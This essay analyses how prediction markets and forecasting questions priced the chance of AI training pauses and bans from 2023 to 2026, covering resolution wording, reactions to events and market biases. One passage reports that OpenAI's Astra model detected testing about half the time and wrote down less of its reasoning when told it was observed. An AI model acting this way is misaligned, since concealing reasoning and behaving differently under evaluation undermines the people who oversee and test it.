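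### Wording for clearer questions

Most of these problems would disappear if question writers defined three things before asking anything.

A frontier run is a pretraining or RL run on a model that the company intends to be more capable than any it has released. Intentions are hard to verify, but companies usually announce what a model is for and rarely publish how much computing power a run uses.

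A training run counts as paused if it stops for a minimum number of consecutive days, or starts at least that many days after a date the company had set. The pause must begin before the deadline, and the ruling comes only after the minimum period has passed. With a 30-day minimum, a pause that began on 20 December would be settled no earlier than 19 January. Slowing a run, withdrawing some tasks from a run that continues, or delaying a release does not count.

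Confirmation comes from the company's published statement or a report by Reuters, the Associated Press or The New York Times, within 14 days of the end of the minimum period. The question writer should specify in advance which source prevails if they disagree about what stopped. Here the news report prevails, because a company has more to gain from a favorable description.

With those definitions, a question for each level of halt could read as follows. The brackets are for the writer to fill in.

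1. Some training at one company: "Will [company] pause at least one frontier run for seven or more consecutive days, beginning before [date], and give safety or security as the main reason?"
2. All the largest runs at one company: "Will [company] pause all its frontier runs, both pretraining and RL, for the same 30 or more consecutive days, beginning before [date], and give safety or security as the main reason?"
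3. The leading companies together: "Will OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all pause all their frontier runs for the same 30 or more consecutive days, beginning before [date], and give safety or security as the main reason?"
4. A national ban: "Will [country] bring into force, before [date], a law, regulation or executive order that forbids training runs above a stated amount of computing power, carries penalties, and stays in force for at least 180 days? The limit must be lower than the computing power of the largest run already completed in that country, as estimated by [named research group]."
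5. An international ban: "Will a legally binding agreement enter into force before [date] under which at least the United States and China forbid training runs above a stated amount of computing power on their own territory, allow inspections, and keep the ban in force for at least 180 days? The limit must be lower than the computing power of the largest run already completed in either country, as estimated by [named research group]."

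The level 1 wording settles each of the five 2026 cases fairly clearly. OpenAI's August and September pauses would count if they stopped at least one run on an unreleased, more capable model. Anthropic's pretraining delay would also count if November was a date the company had actually set. Anthropic's pause of RL environments would count only if a whole run stopped, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra would not count. None of the five clearly meets the level 2 wording. OpenAI's September pause was too short at 11 days, and Anthropic's delay lasted more than 30 days but affected only pretraining.

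The minimum lengths are a matter of judgment. Raising the first from seven days to 14 would exclude OpenAI's September pause. The minimums may also need revising as the technology speeds up. METR estimates, according to WPXI, that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks without progress on such tasks would mean losing about as much improvement as 12 weeks would have in late 2025.

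The size limit is the most important condition in levels 4 and 5. Without it, the question would resolve to Yes even if a government banned only runs far larger than anyone was planning. A duty to report or test models wouldn't satisfy either wording, and neither would a treaty that the two countries had signed but not brought into force. Licensing is harder to classify, because a law that forbids large runs without a license technically forbids them even if officials approve every application. A question writer could exclude that case by adding that no company may receive a license for a run above the limit during the 180 days.

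## How the odds moved from 2023 to 2026

Forecasters had many open letters, hacking incidents and government announcements to react to between the pause letter of March 2023 and Amodei's essay of November 2026. It is hard to tell how much any of these changed the odds of a halt, because many questions opened only after the event that inspired them, and prices on small markets can move when nothing has happened.

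### How to measure a change

Measuring how an event moved the odds requires readings from the same question shortly before and shortly after the event. If the readings come from different questions, the rules may explain the whole difference. Converting both readings to hazard rates accounts for the time left on the contract. This hardly matters over a day or two, but if a contract stands at 10% with 60 days left and still stands at 10% with 30 days left, its hazard rate has doubled. The comparison should also list the week's other news, since the price reflects all of it.

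Small changes may be noise. Kalshi's pause contract rose from 10% to 13% in early June 2026 on almost no trading, which raised its hazard from 18% to 25% a year. Polymarket's contract on a federal AI law once fell 7 points in a day on about $150 of trading. In markets this thin, a move of less than about 7 points is weak evidence of anything unless trading also picked up.

For most of the events below, a reading of the odds is missing from before the event, after it, or both. A missing reading doesn't mean the odds stayed the same. Kalshi's contract page charts the price since trading began, which can fill some of the gaps.

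### The pause letter

The March 2023 letter collected over 25,000 signatures within five weeks, according to Metaculus. Its effect on the odds is unknown because the main questions about a halt opened after the letter was published, so there are no earlier odds to compare. Metaculus opened its question on a joint statement by three companies in May 2023, and its question on pausing all the largest training runs a year after the letter. Manifold's question on American legal restrictions also opened after the letter.

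Even with earlier odds, it would be difficult to isolate the letter's effect. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter's date, and a week after that date TIME published an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky arguing for a worldwide shutdown. Any of the three could have caused a rise in late March.

### Little movement before the autumn of 2025

The first usable series of forecasts comes from the Metaculus question on whether a company will pause all its largest training runs. The implied chance of such a pause stayed between about 4% and 5% a year from October 2024 to June 2025.

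Manifold's copy of the same question fell from 12% in autumn 2024 to 4% in February 2025, which more than halved its hazard, while the Metaculus forecast barely changed. Only two new traders joined the Manifold market between those readings, and about 4,800 mana changed hands. Most likely, a few people on Manifold corrected a price that had been too high.

In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be left to AI. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) cites the agreement as a precedent for cooperation on AI safety. Metaculus put the chance that the two countries would be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030 at 20% in October 2024, just before the agreement, and at 19% in July 2025. If the deadline is the start of 2030, the hazard rose from 4.3% a year to 4.7%, which is too little to count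 as a change.

The two governments reached an agreement about AI, but the odds of a treaty hardly moved. Forecasters may have seen a promise about nuclear weapons as irrelevant to training. Or the agreement may have raised the odds and Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 lowered them again. The readings are nine months apart, which is too long a gap to tell which explanation is right.

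### The October 2025 statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The proposed ban had no end date, unlike the six-month stop that the pause letter had asked companies to make, and would be a level 4 or 5 halt.

The nearest readings are from Metaculus' company question. Its hazard fell from 5.0% a year on 30 June to 0.6% on 2 November, so if the statement raised the odds, something else lowered them by more. The number of forecasters also grew from 85 to 133 in that time, and the newcomers may have been more skeptical. In the week of the statement, Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's AI chips, so it did not appear to be about to stop training.

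Whether a company would pause within ten weeks is the wrong question for judging a call for a ban. A forecaster could have thought the statement made a law more likely by 2030 and still seen no reason for a company to pause that soon.

Manifold's market on a deliberate AI winter was at 24% in September 2025, before the statement, and its market on an international moratorium was at 23% in March 2026, after it. Both markets cover broader halts, but they cover different events, so the one-point difference doesn't show whether the statement changed the odds.

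### Anthropic drops its pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported that the company wanted to avoid slowing down.

No price for Kalshi's pause contract is known from either side of that date. Longterm Wiki saved the contract's page two days after the change, but Kalshi displays prices with rolling digits, and the saved copy contains the full set of digits instead of the price. The copy also contains the price chart's scale, which ran up to 40%. Such charts usually fit their scale to the data, so the contract had probably traded well above June's 13% at some point in its first 14 months.

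Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge should have lowered the odds, but probably not by much. If traders gave each of the four companies an independent 4% chance of pausing, the chance of at least one pause would be 1 − 0.96⁴, or 15%. If dropping the pledge halved Anthropic's chance to 2%, the total would fall to 1 − 0.98 × 0.96³, or 13%. A two-point fall is smaller than the ordinary noise in this market, so the effect might not be visible even in a complete price record.

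Bigger news about Anthropic came that Friday, when the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given an American firm. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* followed the reaction on Polymarket, where the chance that Anthropic would be valued at $500 billion or more in 2026 fell from 90% to 76% and then recovered to 83%. Someone who checked only at the low point would have seen a 14-point drop, half of which soon disappeared, so it is worth checking the odds both the day after any event and about a week later.

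The designation could have made Anthropic more likely to stop training without affecting Kalshi's contract. On the harshest reading of the order, Amazon, Google and Microsoft might have had to stop renting Anthropic the computers it trains on. That would have ended most of its frontier training, but not for safety reasons. Traders gave the designation a 28% chance of surviving in court, and Astral Codex Ten thought the narrower reading, which would have let Anthropic keep renting the computers, was probably right.

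### Kalshi's contract from July on

The last known price for Kalshi's contract is 13%, on 8 June, before any of the events that might have moved it sharply. If nothing had changed traders' minds, the price would have drifted down as the deadline approached. The table shows what it would have been on the dates of the main events, assuming a constant hazard of 25% a year. Readers who find the actual price for one of those dates can compare it with the table's figure instead of with 13%.

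| Date in 2026 | Event | Price if the hazard stayed at June's level | Other news around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 11% | The employee letter, the same month |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its RL pause | 9% | OpenAI's warnings about the hacking ability of its Astra model |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | 7% | An Anthropic researcher's resignation and a letter from leading mathematicians |
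| 25 September | The US announces an AI dialogue with China | 6% | OpenAI's second pause |
| 29 September | White House accord | 6% | News that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 22 November | OpenAI proposes shared thresholds | 3% | Anthropic's stock-market listing |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay | 2% | METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up |

A price of 9% on 12 September would imply a higher hazard (the chance per day) than June's 13%, because less time would remain before the deadline. By the end of November, even 5% would imply more than twice June's hazard.

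From 18 August the comparison becomes less useful, because the price also reflected whether traders expected Kalshi to accept OpenAI's pause. For example, if traders had seen a 45% chance that Kalshi would rule the August pause sufficient, the price would have jumped to about 50% that day, even if they still put the chance of a later qualifying pause at 9%.

### What Pethokoukis took the markets to show

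In July 2026 more than a thousand people in the AI industry signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking Washington to help companies slow down together. James Pethokoukis, a policy analyst who supports faster technological progress, responded on 29 July with *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, published in Faster, Please!. According to its subtitle, prediction markets "could be hinting at just such a possibility".

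Pethokoukis (2026) notes in *FP! Week In Review #43* that the expected dates for AGI on Metaculus and Kalshi had kept moving later, although the news was full of rapid progress. He wonders whether forecasters had expected "paced development" all along, and calls this a theory worth considering. He bases it on these AGI forecasts, not on the price of any pause contract.

The theory doesn't fully explain why forecasters' dates keep slipping. If forecasters had always allowed for a slowdown, their dates would be later than the technology alone suggested, but the dates wouldn't keep slipping unless the odds of a slowdown were rising.

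A drop in the forecast chance of AGI by 2030 doesn't by itself show whether forecasters think a slowdown is more likely or have become less impressed by the technology. Suppose they give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 without a slowdown and 20% with one, and think a slowdown is 20% likely. The overall chance is then 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 50%, or 44%. Raising the odds of a slowdown to 30% lowers the overall chance to 41%, but so does cutting the no-slowdown figure from 50% to about 46%.

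Forecast dates can also slip just because time passes. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year will always expect it about seven years from now, so each year without AGI makes their forecast date a year later. But rapid progress should have raised that chance, so Pethokoukis was right to find the trend puzzling.

He doubted that governments would do much. His reasons included the political divisions in Washington, competition with China and what he saw as the Trump administration's inability to carry out a major governance effort. He also didn't expect profit-seeking companies to act alone, but he was at least partly wrong about that. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported the pause on 18 August, less than three weeks after his article appeared.

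"Paced development" could also mean slower training without a halt, in which case longer timelines would be consistent with very low odds of a pause.

### Amodei's September essay and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over what he saw as the industry's disregard for the risk of human extinction. The essay called for external evaluators within AI companies, capability thresholds and shared standards. Vedomosti's *Anthropic отложила обучение новой модели Claude до января 2027 года* (2026) reports that mathematicians who had won the Fields Medal published a letter the same day on the danger AI poses to science.

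The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly endorsed Amodei's position. Together with Amodei, they head the four companies named in Kalshi's contract. A trader might reasonably have seen this as a sign that a pause had become easier, since each company now had less reason to fear that its rivals would race ahead.

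Traders also had good reasons not to buy. None of the four promised to stop a training run. The Business Times adds that nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for when a model requires extra caution, then moved them as competition increased. Traders who remembered this would have given little weight to another round of agreement. No odds on company pauses or binding halts are known from the days just before or after the essay, so it isn't clear which view prevailed.

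### Washington and Beijing

Government moves in late September were mixed. On September 25 the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. On September 29 Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. The same day, he and six technology companies signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord leaves the companies to police themselves, according to the Associated Press.

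No before-and-after odds are known for any of these, but the rules of the existing questions show which of those questions could have been affected.

The accord is voluntary, so signing it could not resolve the markets on binding halts. It might have raised their odds if traders saw it as a first step toward a law, or lowered them if they thought it would replace one. Trump's vow should have lowered the odds of an American ban, at least while he is president, because he can veto bills. The vow had little bearing on whether a company would pause by choice.

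The dialogue with China matters most for the treaty questions. Two days before the announcement, The Korea Times described a path from voluntary pledges to independent evaluation, and then to binding rules and an international body to enforce them. Talks are an early stage on that path. They also came too late for Polymarket's contract on a US–China "AI safety channel", which had expired four months earlier, so a trader who correctly predicted what the two governments would do could still have lost the bet.

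### Forty percent in October

The next known price is from 10 October, when Polymarket traders put the chance of Anthropic pausing training by the end of the month at 40%. 24/7 Wall St. wrote that people had considered such a pause "fringe just months ago". No earlier price is known for this contract, so the 40% alone doesn't show that the odds had risen.

Kalshi's contract covers Anthropic and three other companies, and it runs two months longer than Polymarket's. If Polymarket's rules required a pause for safety reasons, any pause that satisfied them should also have satisfied Kalshi's. Kalshi's price that day should then have been at least 40%, far above the 5% that June's hazard rate implies. But if Polymarket also counted pauses for other reasons, such as a chip shortage, the comparison fails.

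The 40% was also bound to fall quickly if nothing happened, because the deadline was getting closer. If the daily chance of the event had stayed constant, the price would have dropped to about 24% by 20 October, so a drop of that size wouldn't show that traders had become calmer.

### The November proposals

On 22 November, three days after Anthropic went public, OpenAI proposed capability thresholds that the leading companies would share. It also published a record of how its pretraining had improved and suggested that the industry use this measure to set its pace. A threshold agreed by several companies could lead to a level 3 halt if they all stopped on reaching it, but no known market covers that outcome, and no odds are known from before or after the proposal.

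Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, is harder to classify because it bears on the odds of both a company pause and a binding halt. It announced the six-week delay to pretraining, which is relevant to a company pause. Vedomosti reports that he also wanted the state to be able to suspend a model's training if its safety measures do not match its capabilities, and to tighten controls on the export of advanced chips to China. Those proposals are relevant to a binding halt, though only Congress or the president could adopt them.

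According to the essay, Anthropic had also found more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems and was assigning over 100 employees to safety work. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, WPXI reported, but traders might have reacted more to the vulnerabilities than to the policy ideas. A price change on the day of the essay might therefore not be a response to those ideas, and no odds are known for a pause or a binding halt from just before or after that day.

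### Company pauses and binding halts

The odds of a company pause may well have risen between June and October 2026. No comparable evidence exists on the odds of a binding halt, because all the known odds on treaties, moratoriums and federal laws predate the summer's incidents.

In the most recent comparison available for legal odds, the hazard implied by Polymarket's contract on a federal AI law fell from 52% a year in mid-May to 16% in early June. A few days later, Kalshi's pause contract rose 3 points. Both moves happened on very little trading, but they show that the odds of a law and the odds of a pause don't always move together.

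Raw prices also make binding halts look less responsive to news than they are. Manifold's 23% for a moratorium by the end of 2033 implies a hazard of 3.4% a year. If an alarming event doubled that hazard for a year before it returned to normal, the price would rise only to about 25.5%. Kalshi's contract had less than seven months left in June, and doubling its hazard until the deadline would have raised the price from 13% to 24%. The increase is 2.5 points on Manifold and 11 on Kalshi, mostly because Kalshi's hazard was about seven times as high to begin with. The factor by which each hazard changed is therefore a better basis for comparing the two markets than the number of points each price moved.

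There are reasons to expect the odds of a company pause to rise without a rise in the odds of a wider halt. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Luisa Rodriguez argues that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals each week, so no company wants to go first even if all of them would prefer to slow down. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

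Her account of OpenAI's Astra model shows how little a pause may change. After OpenAI paused its largest run, outside testers found that the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers said they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A trader who had bet on a company pause would have a good case for a payout, but a bet on an industry-wide halt would have gained nothing.

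A pause might also make a law less likely. Some members of the LEAP panel thought governments would feel less need to act if companies restrained themselves. But it could also have the opposite effect, because a company that has already paused may want a law that makes its rivals do the same. Amodei's November essay fits this pattern, since it combined a delay at his own company with a call for government powers over all AI companies.

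### Statements or incidents?

Forecasters have long expected incidents to make limits on AI more likely. Participants in the 2023 workshop thought that even a fairly mild catastrophe would raise the chance of American limits on computing power from 10% to 30%.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the AI security company Gladstone AI, hold a stronger version of this view. They tell Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. They expect a deadly AI incident to change the situation. Their example is a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million, after which Trump negotiates directly with China's president, Xi Jinping. They add that the technology to verify China's compliance with such a deal does not exist yet.

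If they are right, an incident might move the odds on some binding-halt questions far more than on others. An emergency deal between two presidents could count toward Manifold's moratorium market if both governments enforced it and committed to imposing it on other countries. It might not count toward Metaculus' questions, which require a treaty.

In the workshop's story, a treaty also follows an incident, in this case AI-assisted blackmail, but other conditions make the deal easier to reach. Metaculus describes a world where China is at least five years behind and only the US government and three groups of companies can train the most capable models. In November 2026, Amodei said the American lead over China was six to 12 months most of the time. The same incident might not lead to a treaty in the real world, because China would have much less reason to accept American terms.

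Market prices only weakly test the idea that incidents move the odds more than public appeals do. The October 2025 statement is the only appeal with prices for the same question before and after it, and the odds of a company pause fell. No incident has comparable prices. The 40% in October 2026 fits the idea because it followed a summer of break-ins, but it also followed the employee letter and Amodei's first essay. By then, OpenAI had also paused some of its training twice, and Anthropic had announced on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments. Those pauses alone could have convinced traders that another was possible.

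The cause of OpenAI's August pause is unclear. Forlini's report links the company's new security measures to the Hugging Face break-in, while Rodriguez attributes the pause to OpenAI's discovery that Astra was extremely good at hacking. A worrying test result may give a company as much reason to stop as a public appeal or an accident would.

The fairest remaining test is to compare how Kalshi's odds moved after two events between 16 July and 17 August 2026. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in by 16 July, and the employee letter was out by 29 July. OpenAI had not yet announced its pause, so doubts about settlement would not distort the price. If the hazard jumped in the days after 16 July and barely moved after the letter, that would support incidents as the stronger influence on the odds. It would still be a single comparison, on a contract where a few dollars can move the price.

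## Why the odds can mislead

By 26 February 2026, Kalshi's pause contract had drawn $27,258 of trading in 434 days, or about $63 a day. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reports a median Kalshi trade of $35, so the contract averaged the equivalent of fewer than two typical trades a day. A price based on so little trading can be wrong for reasons unrelated to AI, several of which push low odds upward.

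### Small orders

Kalshi displays the price of the last trade, so a single buyer can change the apparent odds. Suppose sellers are offering 100 Yes shares at 13 cents, 200 at 15 cents and 300 at 20 cents. Someone who buys all 600 spends $103, and the site then shows a 20% chance of a pause instead of 13%, although nothing has happened at any AI company.

A trader who still thinks the probability is 13% could buy No at 80 cents. On 300 shares her expected profit is $21, but she has to put up $240 and wait for the deadline. If she doesn't bother, the market's odds stay at 20%.

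Small orders can push a price up or down, but a contract at 3 cents can fall by at most 3 cents, while it can rise by 20 or more. Large errors in low odds are therefore nearly always overestimates.

Thin trading does less harm when many offers are close to the current price. On a Kalshi contract about inflation in April 2025, the best offer covered only $33.60 of Yes shares, but another $3,336 was available one cent higher. The pause contract was also busier than most that Bürgi and colleagues studied; the median contract in their sample had $8,982 staked on it. They found that even among the most heavily traded fifth, low-priced contracts won less often than their prices implied, so more trading would not necessarily have corrected the price.

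The Asterisk essay found a link between heavier trading and accuracy, but the link was not statistically significant in markets lasting less than 90 days. Light trading is therefore a somewhat weaker reason to doubt Polymarket's three-week October contract than Kalshi's two-year one.

### Money tied up until the deadline

Suppose a pause has a 1% chance of happening within a year and Yes costs 5 cents. A trader can correct this price by buying No at 95 cents. The expected payout is 99 cents, so her expected return is 4.2% (0.99/0.95 − 1). Kalshi's fee for accepting an offer, at the rate in *Makers and Takers*, is 0.07 × P × (1 − P), where P is the price in dollars. Here the fee is a third of a cent, which lowers her expected return to 3.8%.

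She could instead buy a one-year US Treasury bill. If the bill pays 4%, she does better buying it than betting against the mistaken price. If it pays 3%, buying No earns her less than a percentage point more, with a 1% chance of losing her whole stake. Interest from the platform can reverse the decision, because if it pays 3% on money in open positions, No returns almost 7% in total. Both rates change, so the comparison should use the rates from the same day as the market price.

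Let t be the true chance of a halt, T the time left in years, and r the interest rate available elsewhere minus whatever the platform pays. Ignoring fees, buying No is worthwhile only if (1 − t)/(1 − p) is greater than 1 + rT, so the price p can stay as high as

p = 1 − (1 − t)/(1 + rT).

If the true chance t is 1% and the interest rate r is 4%, the price of a one-year contract can stay at 4.8%. With 207 days left, as Kalshi's contract had in June 2026, it can stay at 3.2%. For that month's actual price of 13%, the formula gives a true chance of 11%, so tied-up money could account for about two of the 13 points. Interest pushes low odds up much more than it pushes them down because buying Yes ties up far less money than buying No.

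The formula also gives a reason to trust the price more when T is small, because the error shrinks as T does. Bürgi and colleagues describe an earlier study by Page and Clemen that found this pattern on Intrade, a prediction market that has since shut down. Unlikely outcomes were overpriced long before a market closed, but prices near the close showed no significant error.

### People who know first

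A company's leaders and some of its staff know about a pause before outside traders do. For example, the people preparing Anthropic's pretraining run must have known about its delay by the time Amodei announced it.

Something similar has happened on Manifold. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, was preparing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed it. On 20 May, ten days before publication, a user who knew about the statement opened a market on whether a well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month.

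Traders without inside knowledge quickly pushed the price down from 50% to 10%. People who had heard about the statement bought Yes, and bets of around 300 mana, then worth about $3, were enough to make the price jump. The center worried that a leak would spoil the launch and asked the user to delete the market. He sold his shares and passed the request to Manifold, which had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets and left the market up.

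Another trader had seen the text, the signatories and the release date. He told two others, and all three bought heavily. They then flooded the comments with jokes to make the buying look like a prank. Several insiders agreed not to pay more than 55%, which let them keep buying shares cheaply without revealing how much they knew.

One of Manifold's best forecasters was 95% sure that somebody had inside information. But the same people were also buying shares in markets with June and July deadlines, so on 29 May he put the chance of Yes at only 55%. He bet on No and lost. The next morning a signatory kept refreshing the center's web page until the statement appeared, then bought enough Yes shares to raise the price from 59% to 92%. The center announced the statement on Twitter 24 minutes later.

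Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading hurts other traders but makes the price more accurate for people who only read it. Here, insiders improved the price by lifting it from 10% to around 50% about a week early. But they also deliberately held it there, so a reader on 29 May saw roughly even odds of something that several traders knew was about to happen.

Insiders have made money on Kalshi as well. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) describes a contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. After his stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, members bought No. The price of Yes fell from about 70 cents to 30, and Bezos did not attend.

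Bartlett and O'Hara studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that informed trading moved prices more in markets about one company or person than in broader markets, such as those on inflation or a stock index. Traders in the narrower markets also overpaid for Yes at every price level. The people who had posted the offers earned an average of 1.91 cents a contract, compared with 0.82 cents in the broader markets. If pause contracts behave like other contracts about named companies, their odds will usually be slightly too high, except when someone who knows the answer starts trading.

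Kalshi bars the four companies' staff and anyone with material non-public information from trading its pause contract. Only the second ban would cover an employee's relative or an engineer at a firm that rents computers to Anthropic, and that ban is harder to enforce. If the bans work, readers lose the early warning from insider trading that Astral Codex Ten values.

On 13 November 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), Kalshi's federal regulator, ordered the company to halt contracts on what President Trump would say. They included one on the nicknames he would use before 2027, according to Engadget's *CFTC tells Kalshi to stop letting people bet on Trump's speeches*. A White House teleprompter operator had reportedly made more than $100,000 betting on the president's words. The agency objected that such contracts settle on one person's conduct, which may be "neither independently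 generated nor externally verifiable", as quoted in CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order*. In other words, the person can change what he does because of the bet, and outsiders may be unable to check what he did. Kalshi complied, though its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, opposed the order.

The order did not concern AI, so applying its reasoning to pause contracts is an inference. The reasoning fits because a few executives decide whether to pause, and outsiders can't easily see whether a training run has stopped. But a pause costs much more than a remark. The head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase once ended a call with investors by reading out words that people had bet on, in a market worth about $50,000. Nobody would delay a frontier model by six weeks to win that much. An employee who can choose the wording or date of an announcement can influence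 the result at less expense.

### What traders believe and what the price shows

Even without insiders, the price can differ from the average trader's belief. The economist Charles Manski showed this with a simple model, which Bürgi and colleagues summarize. In the model, every trader has the same amount of money and bets all of it on whichever side seems underpriced. The two sides balance only when the share of traders buying Yes equals the price of Yes.

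Every Yes buyer must believe the chance is at least p, and every No buyer must believe it is at most p. The average belief is lowest when the Yes buyers believe exactly p and the No buyers believe zero, which gives p × p, or p². It is highest when the Yes buyers are certain and the No buyers believe exactly p, which gives p + (1 − p)p, or 2p − p². At a price of 13%, the average belief could therefore be anywhere from 1.7% to 24%.

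Few real traders bet everything they have. In later models, also covered in *Makers and Takers*, the price equals the average belief if traders' beliefs are spread symmetrically and they size their bets to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth. That is a reasonable defense of large markets, but Bürgi and colleagues doubt that people on Kalshi size their bets this way, because most stakes are so small.

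Play money also weakens the incentive to correct bad odds. A Manifold trader can put 100 mana on a moratorium because she would like to see one, and anyone who bets against her can win only mana. This probably pushes up the odds of dramatic outcomes, though nobody seems to have measured the effect on halt markets. According to the Asterisk essay, its author's company had AI forecasters running on models such as GPT-4 Turbo in January 2024, and they outperformed most of the people on a play-money market. If so, the human traders were leaving many mistakes uncorrected.

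On the other hand, mana seems to matter to the people who collect it. One trader put more than 150,000 mana, or about $1,500, into the 2023 statement market on its last day. The Asterisk essay found too few shared questions to tell whether the cash markets are more accurate than Manifold or Metaculus.

Metaculus avoids the gap between prices and beliefs by asking for probabilities directly, but its forecasters choose which questions to answer. People who worry about AI are probably overrepresented on a question about pausing it. They might expect a pause because the danger seems obvious to them, or doubt one because years of warnings have changed so little, so it is unclear whether self-selection raises or lowers the forecast. Using the median limits the influence of extreme forecasts, because a few people who enter 90% raise it no more than if they had entered 20%, provided both figures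 are above the median.

### Unclear rules

Traders also have to price the chance of a mistaken ruling. Let e be the chance of the event and s the chance that the platform rules correctly, whether or not the event happens. The price should then be

es + (1 − e)(1 − s).

If a halt has a 2% chance and the platform resolves the question correctly 97% of the time, a contract that pays $1 on Yes is worth 4.9 cents. More than half of that value comes from the chance that the platform resolves to Yes by mistake. Unclear rules pull prices toward 50%, so they inflate low odds.

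Astral Codex Ten argues that people make too much of bad rulings, since Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand. If rulings were 99.9% accurate, the same contract would be worth only 2.1 cents. But most of those markets are about things like scores and prices, and a contract that depends on the word "pause" is much more likely than average to cause a dispute.

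### Payouts after a catastrophe

Winning a bet is worthless if everyone is dead or money has lost its value. Suppose traders see a 20% chance of a halt, a 70% chance of no halt and no disaster, and a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe because training wasn't halted. People who buy No gain nothing in the last case, so they ignore it. The price of Yes settles at 20/90, or about 22%, which is slightly higher than the 20% chance traders see of a halt.

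The market price can also be too low. If governments halt AI only after a catastrophe has ruined the economy, people who bet on Yes win worthless money. Suppose a halt has a 20% chance, 5 percentage points of which come from halts like that, and there is no disaster in the 80% of cases without a halt. The price then falls to 15/95, or 16%.

Neither version matters much for a contract that ends within months. If the chance of such a catastrophe before the deadline is 1%, a price that would otherwise be 13% rises to 13.1% in the first version and falls to 12.1% in the second. The problem is larger for Manifold's moratorium market, which runs to the end of 2033 and attracts people who take AI catastrophe seriously.

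### The accuracy record

Several of these errors should make unlikely outcomes too expensive, a pattern economists call the favorite–longshot bias. Three studies measured it on the cash markets: *Makers and Takers*, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), and *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026).

| Study | Sample | Prices under about 10 cents | Politics and technology |
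|---|---|---|---|
| Bürgi and colleagues | Kalshi, 2021 to April 2025: 313,972 prices, of which 106,209 were 1 to 10 cents | Buyers lost over 60% of their money | 26,819 political prices: cheap Yes shares won about 2 points less often than their price implied |
| Le | Kalshi, 2021 to 2025: 64.7 million trades in 210,608 contracts | Leaves out prices below 5 cents | 6,609 political contracts: prices too close to 50% |
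| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe | Polymarket, November 2022 to March 2026: 560.9 million purchases, of which 100.7 million were under 10 cents | Buyers lost 19 cents per dollar | Losses per dollar of 46 cents in politics and 19 cents in technology |

The Kalshi loss of over 60% covers only the last ten days before a market closed, when many outcomes are nearly certain. Kalshi's lowest price is one cent, so a buyer of a contract with a 0.1% chance of paying out loses 90% on average, even if every trader knows the true odds. This price floor probably explains part of the loss, but it has little effect on a contract priced at 13 cents.

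The 19-cent loss on Polymarket depends heavily on the method of averaging, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 47 cents to a gain of 8. Buyers lost 6% if each contract counts equally, but gained 4% if all the contracts on one event count as one. Events with many contracts, such as elections with many candidates, tended to have the worst returns. A pause contract usually stands alone, so it may need less correction than the 19-cent loss suggests.

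A large percentage loss can also come from a tiny error in probability. On Polymarket, shares costing under 10 cents paid out only 0.23 percentage points less often than their prices implied. An error that small hardly affects whether a halt looks likely or unlikely, but it does matter to someone who multiplies the odds by a very large cost.

For prices between 5 and 95 cents, Le gives a correction. If Yes prices have no separate tendency to be too high or too low, the corrected probability is

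p* = pᵇ / (pᵇ + (1 − p)ᵇ),

where b measures how far prices have been squeezed toward 50%. A b of 1 leaves the price unchanged. For Kalshi's political contracts more than a month from settlement, b was 1.73, which turns June's 17% for a federal AI law into 6%. On Polymarket, b averaged 1.45 for politics, which turns 9% into 3%. The corrected odds are much closer together than the raw prices were.

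The pause contract is harder to correct because Kalshi lists it under science and technology, a category Le doesn't have. Its 13% becomes 4% if it behaves like a political contract, or 14% if it behaves like an entertainment contract, for which b was 0.96. *Makers and Takers* implies about 11% based on its political results, although these cover only a contract's last ten days. A reader could defend any figure from 4% to 14%, so quoting a corrected price to a tenth of a percent would overstate its precision.

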